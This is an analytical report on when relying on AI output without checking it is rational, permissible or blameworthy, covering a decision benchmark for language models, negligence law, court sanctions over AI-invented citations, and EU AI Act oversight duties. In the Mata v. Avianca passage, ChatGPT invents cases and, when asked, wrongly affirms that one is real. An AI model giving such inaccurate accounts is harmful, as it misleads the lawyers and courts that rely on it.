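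In 74 of the scenarios, the decision-maker works with two partners and may later replace one of them. The decision-maker can test either partner before starting. Testing is the best choice in 42 of these scenarios and a waste in the other 32. In one of those 32, a test costs 0.30 and reduces the expected loss by only 0.046.

The seven language models making the decisions tended to test too much. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where it should not have, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. Together, the models bought 108 such tests, 61 of which would have had no value even if free. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 skipping 8 of the 42. The best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the optimal choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

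Counting only the accepted errors would have missed the wasted tests, while the models that wasted money would have looked careful if only tests were counted. The benchmark shows that a researcher can apply an effort-relative standard exactly and use it to identify both too little checking and too much. But each test had a stated fee in the same units as the losses. An office worker gets tired and has to guess how long a check will take and what an error would lead to, and the benchmark does not establish how well she would do under those conditions.

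### Rational reliance and blind compliance

Liu and colleagues criticised outcome measures because such measures can't separate people who rely on an AI for good reasons from people who comply blindly. To look for a difference in behaviour, they recorded 77 participants' mouse and keyboard activity. People who let few planted errors through read the task carefully at the start and edited text after pasting it. People who let many through skipped the initial reading, pasted whole sections and often went back to the model's answers. Some hesitated over a wrong answer, asked a follow-up question, and then accepted it.

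However, Liu and colleagues judged overreliance by the planted errors that remained in people's final work. The patterns they found therefore tend to accompany bad outcomes, but we can't tell from them whether someone who pasted a section had judged that checking it wasn't worth the time. They also set the time limits so that participants would need the model's help to finish, which made each minute of checking harder to spare.

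Rational reliance and blind compliance look the same in a single case, but they lead to different behaviour when L or V changes. Someone who relies rationally accepts the script for the chart and checks the one for tax receipts, while someone who complies blindly accepts both. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing either variable for the same person, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did when they raised the bonus for solving a maze correctly. Rational reliance doesn't require calculation, so a bookkeeper who simply checks whatever goes to donors is relying rationally if that rule is usually right about what to check.

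The effort-relative definition can therefore also count a lucky choice as appropriate. By its standard, the blind complier did nothing wrong when she accepted the chart script, because checking it wasn't worth the effort. That one choice is weak evidence about how she decides, just as we learn little from one correct output about whether she should have accepted it.

### Objections to counting effort

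Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that the effort of checking is hard to observe and differs between people, so a verdict based on V may be impossible to confirm. But many verdicts don't require a precise figure. The check on the tax script, for example, would still have been worthwhile if it had taken two hours instead of six minutes. Researchers can also time a group of people who have to check the same kind of output, and use the typical figure.

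L is usually less certain than V, but a rough value is often enough for it too. If a wrong tax receipt lost 200 minutes instead of 2,000, the six-minute check would still save 13 minutes on average. In close cases, it will remain uncertain whether to check, but the choice will make little difference to the expected time lost.

If a lazy person can set V at whatever she likes, she can excuse any failure to check by saying that she finds checking very unpleasant. The definition therefore needs a common rate for effort, such as ordinary working time. Even without one, the excuse has limits. If the bookkeeper makes no mistakes of her own, each minute of her work would have to count as more than 16 minutes of repairs before she could skip the six-minute check on the tax script.

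Relying on advice without checking it is hard to excuse when the check is quick and the stakes are high. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Seventy-five percent of the pilots did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. The cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, and checking them would have taken seconds. Shutting down a working engine could have destroyed the aircraft.

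The objection is stronger when other people bear most of the loss. A definition for general use therefore has to count everyone's losses in L, which makes L harder to estimate.

The effort-relative definition can also hide harm. Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers each accept a chart script, and each is right to do so. About 100 of the scripts are faulty, and repairing the charts takes 10,000 minutes in total, whereas checking all 1,000 scripts would have taken 50,000. Effort-relative overreliance is then zero. This is a good reason to keep counting accepted errors, but not to call them all bad decisions. Reducing the harm would require scripts that are more reliable or easier to check.

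The hardest problem is deciding which error rate to use. In the last row of the table, the check is worth making at the true rate but not at the rate the bookkeeper estimated. Judging her by her own estimate would excuse her even if she never looked for evidence, but the true rate is something she may have had no way to find out.

A compromise is to use the error rate that a sensible person would estimate from easily available evidence, including a few spot-checks. Fok and Weld's definition requires a similar choice, since it depends on what information a person's expectations should rest on. The true error rate is appropriate for measuring how much someone lost by not checking, and the rate they could have estimated is appropriate for judging whether they chose well.

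Evidence about an aid's reliability also has to concern the kind of output the user is deciding whether to check. Bahner and colleagues exposed half of their participants to faults that the aid failed to report. These participants later monitored the system more closely between alarms, but they verified the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. That was a sensible response if the diagnoses were still reliable, but it would have looked careless if judged by a single error rate for the whole system.

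Knowing the true error rate doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 24 of their scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence so far. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones. A user who is told the true error rate may likewise skip a worthwhile check, and the effort-relative definition would then count her choice as overreliance without any dispute about what she believed.

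### Is saving effort a misalignment?

Holstein and colleagues say that incentives are misaligned whenever effort leads a person to accept an AI's answer even though she would be more accurate on her own. In the earlier example, she is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, and a right answer is worth £2 more to her than a wrong one. Solving the task herself would therefore gain her 20p on average, but she would pay 30p to avoid the effort, so she accepts the AI's answer.

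If those amounts include everyone's gains and losses, nothing is misaligned. Solving the task herself improves the expected result by 20p but takes 30p of effort. If the employer paid her a 33p bonus to offset that effort, she would solve the task as if it took none, and 10p of value would be lost each time.

The label fits when more depends on the answer than she gains or loses herself. Let S be the full difference between a right and a wrong answer for everyone affected. Someone who counted all of this, along with her own effort, would accept the AI's answer when P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/S. The bonus that gives a worker this threshold is

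θ = (λ/P_H)(1 − (γ + β)/S).

If S is £2, the amount she stands to gain or lose, the right bonus is zero. If S is £10, the right bonus is about 27p, and she should solve the task unless the AI is at least 87% likely to be right. The right bonus approaches the 33p that Holstein and colleagues recommend only when S is so large that her effort hardly matters.

Their discussion partly supports this reading. They are most concerned about work such as medical diagnosis and legal review, where people are busy and their pay may not reflect the value of an independent judgement. In those jobs, S is much larger than γ + β. They also suggest that the effort of solving a task may help workers keep their skills, a further benefit that could justify a larger bonus.

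The experiment also shows that participants' effort had value. It had a five-minute limit so that time spent solving one photograph would leave less for the others. Extra mental load is estimated to account for about 26% of the drop in the number of photographs people finished with the targeted bonus. Whether the more accurate answers were worth the effort depends on the value of a correct label, which the experiment specified only through participants' pay.

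### Choosing a definition

A court that wants to know how many invented citations reach it can count them without knowing how long each lawyer would have taken to check. Outcome-based counts also work for comparing two versions of a tool, provided people see the same outputs and errors with each. But they are a poor guide to whether a particular user made a sensible choice.

Strategy-graded reliance fits decisions where the effort of checking has already been made or is small compared with the stakes. A doctor who has already read a scan and disagrees with the AI saves no effort by deferring to it, so she should go with whichever of them is more likely to be right. The decision-theoretic definition suits experiments on decisions like hers, because researchers can use it to tell whether people follow the AI too often or in the wrong cases.

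The effort-relative definition is the best guide to whether someone should have checked a summary, script or other work that they handed over to avoid doing it themselves. It must include the condition about the best alternative, and L must count other people's losses. The definition also helps an employer decide what to do about skipped checks. Reminders or training could help if staff skip six-minute checks that would save 44 minutes, but telling them to check everything would waste their time if the skipped checks take 50 minutes and would save only four.

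An experimenter who plants known errors can report both how many of them people accept and what share of the skipped checks were worth making. To judge which checks were worth making, she can time the people who check and tell participants what they would lose by accepting each error. If people accept many errors but skip few worthwhile checks, the developer should reduce the error rate or the effort of checking before asking users to be more careful.

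## What follows for blaming users

The effort-relative definition shows whether a skipped check was worth making, but not whether the person who skipped it is to blame. She may have had a duty to check however much effort it took, or her employer may have left her no time to check.

### Four judgements

Arguments about blame often run together four judgements about accepting an output unchecked:

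- It was rational for the user if it had the lowest expected cost for her.
- It was permissible if it broke no duty that she owed to other people.
- It was excusable if it was wrong, but she had little real choice or could not have known better.
- She is liable if the law can make her pay for it or punish her.

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifying an act, which means arguing that it was permissible, from excusing it, which means admitting that it was wrong but denying full responsibility.

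Rationality, permissibility, blame and legal liability can diverge in a single case. Suppose the bookkeeper skips the six-minute check on the script for tax receipts. On average, this saves her two minutes and wastes 90 minutes of other people's time, so it is rational for her but not permissible. If her manager had told her at eleven at night that she would lose her job unless the receipts went out in the next five minutes, she would be excused, at least in part. If a donor then sues over a wrong receipt, the charity will usually have to pay, because employers are legally responsible for their employees' carelessness at work.

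Judges also distinguish between breaking a rule and deserving a penalty. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated citations, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

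### The Learned Hand test

The law of negligence has a test with almost the same structure as the condition for when a check is worthwhile. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which an American appeals court had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, hit a tanker and sunk. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of taking a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). The owner is careless if he skips a precaution when

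B < PL.

The bargee had been away for 21 hours in a busy wartime harbour, and the court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

For an AI output, the burden in Hand's test is the verification cost V, and the right-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average. But Hand's L includes losses to other people, so a choice can fail the test even if it was rational for the person who made it.

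The analyst with the flood report was right to skip a seven-hour check when an error would lead only to 20 hours of repairs. Now suppose that one error in 50 would lead the town to build its flood wall too low, causing £5 million of damage. An error then loses £100,000 on average. If her time is worth £40 an hour, the check costs £280. With an error rate of 0.1 and a detection rate of 0.8, it prevents an average loss of

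0.1 × 0.8 × £100,000 = £8,000,

so skipping it is careless.

The test also applies to other precautions. Reading the report and writing the summary herself would cost £400 and, if she makes no mistakes, prevent an average loss of £10,000. That is £2,000 more than the check prevents, for an extra £120 of her time, so reasonable care here means not using the AI's summary at all.

Believing that errors were rarer doesn't excuse her, because the test depends on what a reasonable person in her position would have expected. Lawyers in the early cases often said they were "unaware" that an AI could invent material. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that such inventions are a foreseeable engineering risk, which makes that defence harder to accept. It also doesn't excuse her that everyone in her office skips the check. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners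 responsible for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs had such radios.

Courts rarely have figures like these, and juries usually hear about "reasonable care" instead of a formula. Courts judge carelessness by what people could expect beforehand, but negligence also requires harm. If two analysts skip the same check and only one summary contains an error, only the analyst who wrote that summary can face a claim.

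### Lawyers must check whatever it costs

Lawyers who file documents in court have a stricter duty. An early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by the citations after the airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions. One of the man's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer that it was. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases in *Mata*.

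A more recent case, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026), tests the argument from cost more directly, because the lawyer offered cost as an excuse. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited in a brief did not exist. According to Judge Failla, he said he had given up his subscription to a legal database because of its "prohibitive cost" and hadn't had time to visit a bar association library, where he could have used one. He had run the brief through AI programs three times but had never checked the citations himself.

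The judge accepted neither excuse. Rule 11, the federal rule on court filings, requires an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", which sounds like Hand's test. But an appeals court had held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must at least read the cases they cite. After the lawyer filed false citations twice more, the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a decision on its merits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client's remedy would be to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

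His state of mind and finances did affect the penalty. As National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) explains, the judge had to find bad faith before imposing sanctions on her own initiative, and she found that he either knew his citations were unsound or avoided finding out. In October 2026 she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had exposed the false citations. She had cut the fees by 10%, largely because he could not afford to pay much.

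This case doesn't show what a judge would do about a check that really takes days. One of the false citations gave a volume and page number that led to part of an unrelated criminal appeal, so anyone who looked it up would have seen the mistake at once. The lawyer had also cited the correct case in an earlier letter. Still, the rule has no exception for slow checks, and a lawyer who can't read a case can choose not to cite it.

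Running the brief through more software could not adequately replace reading. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested automated checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. The best scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors a checker finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Misrepresentations of a case's content were the hardest errors to detect.

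Penalties are often smaller than in *Flycatcher*. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, a case in which the sanction for invented citations was $5,000.

The number of known cases has grown quickly. Charlotin's database listed 116 in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 712 by late December, about 90% of them decided that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). Vaquill, a legal software company, reports 2,184 as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The exact number is uncertain, because *From Process to Evidence* had already reported more than 2,293 in July.

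These counts don't show whether lawyers check more or less than before. The database also covers people without lawyers, and it includes only cases that a court noticed. AI use has risen too. *From Process to Evidence* cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. The number of filings with false citations could therefore rise even if each lawyer who used AI checked more carefully.

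Professional guidance leaves somewhat more room for judgement. Formal Opinion 512 (2024) from the American Bar Association, the main national body for US lawyers, advises that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". So lawyers can check less when the error rate p is low, but not merely because V is high.

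Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to review it carefully and make sure that it contains no fabricated material. The filer's signature certifies that they did so. *From Process to Evidence* objects that lawyers don't have the error rates they would need to decide how much checking is enough.

### When checking is compulsory

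A duty to check would remove the bookkeeper's option of accepting a script unchecked, so she would have to check it or write her own. For the rough chart, when a check took 57 minutes, accepting the script unchecked lost her 10 minutes on average, and her next best option was to write her own in 60. The duty would therefore make her lose 50 more minutes on average. This is a good reason to limit such duties to work where errors are usually serious, like court filings.

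This is the problem behind Yuvaraj's verification-value paradox, the hypothesis that checking cancels out most of what AI saves lawyers. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, the net value of AI is the gain in efficiency minus the cost of verification.

That article gives an invented example of a research task that would take a lawyer ten hours alone. An AI does it quickly and cites 25 cases, but the lawyer then has to check whether each case exists and supports the point, which could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per case, and at 24 minutes per case the AI would save no time.

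Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies to Yuvaraj that lawyers already check everything, including memos from junior colleagues, and that editing a draft is faster than writing one. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no studies that time lawyers at work, but it gives no timings itself.

Part of the disagreement is about whether reading the 25 cases counts as extra work caused by using AI. A careful lawyer working without AI would also have to read them. If that takes eight of her ten hours, AI saves her the two hours she would have spent finding the cases and writing.

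The time a lawyer saves by having an AI find cases shrinks if some of the cases don't exist, because she has to replace them. The saving can disappear if the AI has missed an important case, since she can find the gap only by redoing the research. Yuvaraj's hypothesis is therefore most plausible for research that has to be complete, and much less plausible for redrafting a letter whose facts the lawyer already knows.

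The lawyer still has options despite the paradox. *From Process to Evidence* lists several for when checking takes a lot of effort. She can turn down the job, do it without the tool, or use the tool only for parts she can check. She can also check everything anyway, or check what she can and accept the risk on the rest, though this may leave her liable. She can't rely on the output without reviewing it. In the cases about invented citations, the lawyer's duty is essentially to check the output or not use it.

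This choice is much harder for people without a lawyer. *From Process to Evidence* cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. Someone facing eviction may be unable to check a chatbot's legal argument or write her own, yet in New York she has the same duties as a lawyer when she signs a court document.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts posted on Reddit of people using AI for legal advice, along with 5,341 reactions. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Most accounts didn't mention checking, though these people may have checked without saying so. The study concludes that verification falls on those least equipped to do it.

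### Employers and designers

A bank employee has to review 20 loan recommendations in an eight-hour day. The recommendations come from a language model, which misapplied the bank's lending rules in one out of ten. Checking a recommendation takes 50 minutes, so she has time for nine. If the bank tells her to check all 20, she can't comply. She may be careless about which nine she picks, but she isn't to blame for leaving eleven unchecked.

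Targets can have the same effect even when no one tells staff to skip checks. The software company that He and colleagues studied aimed to double its engineers' output of code changes, and the number of changes per reviewer doubled too. Holstein and colleagues trace overreliance to incentives rather than to the worker alone, and the bonuses in their experiment sharply reduced unchecked acceptance.

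A written policy doesn't fix this. *From Process to Evidence* describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. The policy did not specify how much checking the tool and the task required. The lawyer had to attend training courses on AI tools.

Designers influence V more than anyone else. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers each use ten AI-written scripts a year, and each check takes 50 minutes. If the developer spends 500 hours adding notes that cut the check to 15 minutes, the bookkeepers together save more than 5,800 hours a year, assuming they check every script. None of them could have made that improvement with so little work.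 A developer who instead makes an answer easy to copy and its source hard to find makes users more likely to accept the answer unchecked.

Many developers deal with errors through disclaimers. ChatGPT has long carried a notice that it can make mistakes, and OpenAI's terms of use make users responsible for evaluating output before they use or share it. Such a warning may correct a user's belief that the AI is never wrong. But it is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help her decide which ones to check, and it doesn't make checking quicker. If she followed it by checking every answer, she would save almost no time on tasks where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. A developer can't fairly advertise the time users save by accepting output unchecked and also expect them to spend that time checking it.

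A disclaimer is also an arrangement between the developer and the user. A donor who receives a wrong tax receipt never agreed to it.

### Blame without control

The bank employee might become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

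One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to think it had closed. The light showed only whether the system had told the valve to close. Elish argues that the operators took much of the blame for an accident that the control room's design had helped cause.

The idea of a moral crumple zone applies only when the person has limited control. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* was not in one, because he chose his tools and could have looked up the cases. The bank employee would be in one if the bank blamed her for an error in the eleven recommendations she had no time to check. Jarmak's similar rule for engineers is to assign responsibility only where control exists.

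Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer have tried to measure how much a person contributes. In *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation* (2020), they define human responsibility as the share of the uncertainty in the final outcome that remains once we know what the automation did. In a simplified version for an AI recommendation A and a final decision Z, it is

H(Z | A) / H(Z).

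H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final decision, and H(Z | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation.

Suppose the AI recommends approving half of the loans and rejecting half. If the employee accepts every recommendation, her score is 0% because the AI's answer determines the decision. If she checks all of them and corrects the 10% that are wrong, split equally between wrong approvals and wrong rejections, her score is 47%. If the bank's schedule gives her time to check only nine of the 20, picked at random, she corrects 4.5% of the recommendations on average and her score falls to about 26%, so the schedule nearly halves her influence on the decisions.

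Douer and Meyer present the score as a measure of causal responsibility. It shows how much influence she has, but not whether she uses it well, since she would also score 47% if she reversed one recommendation in ten at random. It doesn't measure blame either, because an employee with plenty of time could reduce hers to zero by never checking anything. Douer and Meyer also calculate the score of someone who uses the system as well as possible. That score is more useful for deciding how much to expect of her, because a real user can't lower it by being lazy.

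Douer and Meyer tested the model in *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021), using two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with an AI's help. The model's predictions correlated strongly with people's actual influence and with how responsible they felt. However, people who were poor at the task and had a much better system followed it less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was best. Douer and Meyer conclude that giving a person a formal role in a decision doesn't ensure that she contributes much to it.

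### Why users keep some of the blame

Users usually decide when to use the tool. The bookkeeper can use an AI's script for a rough chart and write her own for tax receipts. This reply is weaker for someone whose employer requires her to use AI, or for someone who can't afford a lawyer.

Users also tend to know the stakes better than anyone else. A developer may see the same request whether the script is for a chart or 2,000 tax receipts. The developer can reduce p and V for everyone, but often only the bookkeeper knows L. So even with a well-designed tool, she is responsible for checking more carefully when an error would do more harm.

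The third reply is that penalties keep lawyers checking, as *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* argues. If judges excused every lawyer who was short of time, lawyers could take on more cases than they could handle and then use that excuse. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* had chosen to cancel his subscription, so excusing him because of its cost would have rewarded that choice.

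But a penalty improves checking only if the person can check. Fining the bank employee for each error she misses won't give her time to review the other eleven recommendations. Fining the bank might, because the bank can hire another reviewer or send her fewer recommendations. Excusing companies weakens their incentives, just as excusing users weakens users' incentives. Willison (2026) quotes an argument, tagged with the name of the security expert Bruce Schneier, that a company should be as liable for errors in AI-written summaries as for errors by human writers. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by replacing their writers with AI.

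More than one party can be at fault. If the bank employee has time for nine checks and makes none, she is at fault for those nine and the bank for the other eleven. The developer may also be at fault if it could easily have made each check quicker.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for human oversight in a similar way. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, including most that assess a person's creditworthiness, the oversight duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its work.

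Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and decide to ignore or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

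Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act doesn't specify how much time an overseer should have, but a bank that gave its employee time for only nine of 20 checks would probably struggle to argue that it had supported her properly.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

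Even then, these rules wouldn't cover most of the work in this report's examples. The bookkeeper's scripts aren't high-risk. The Act's category for the administration of justice covers AI that helps courts research and interpret the law, but not a chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft a brief. The court's own rules would still require her to check her citations.
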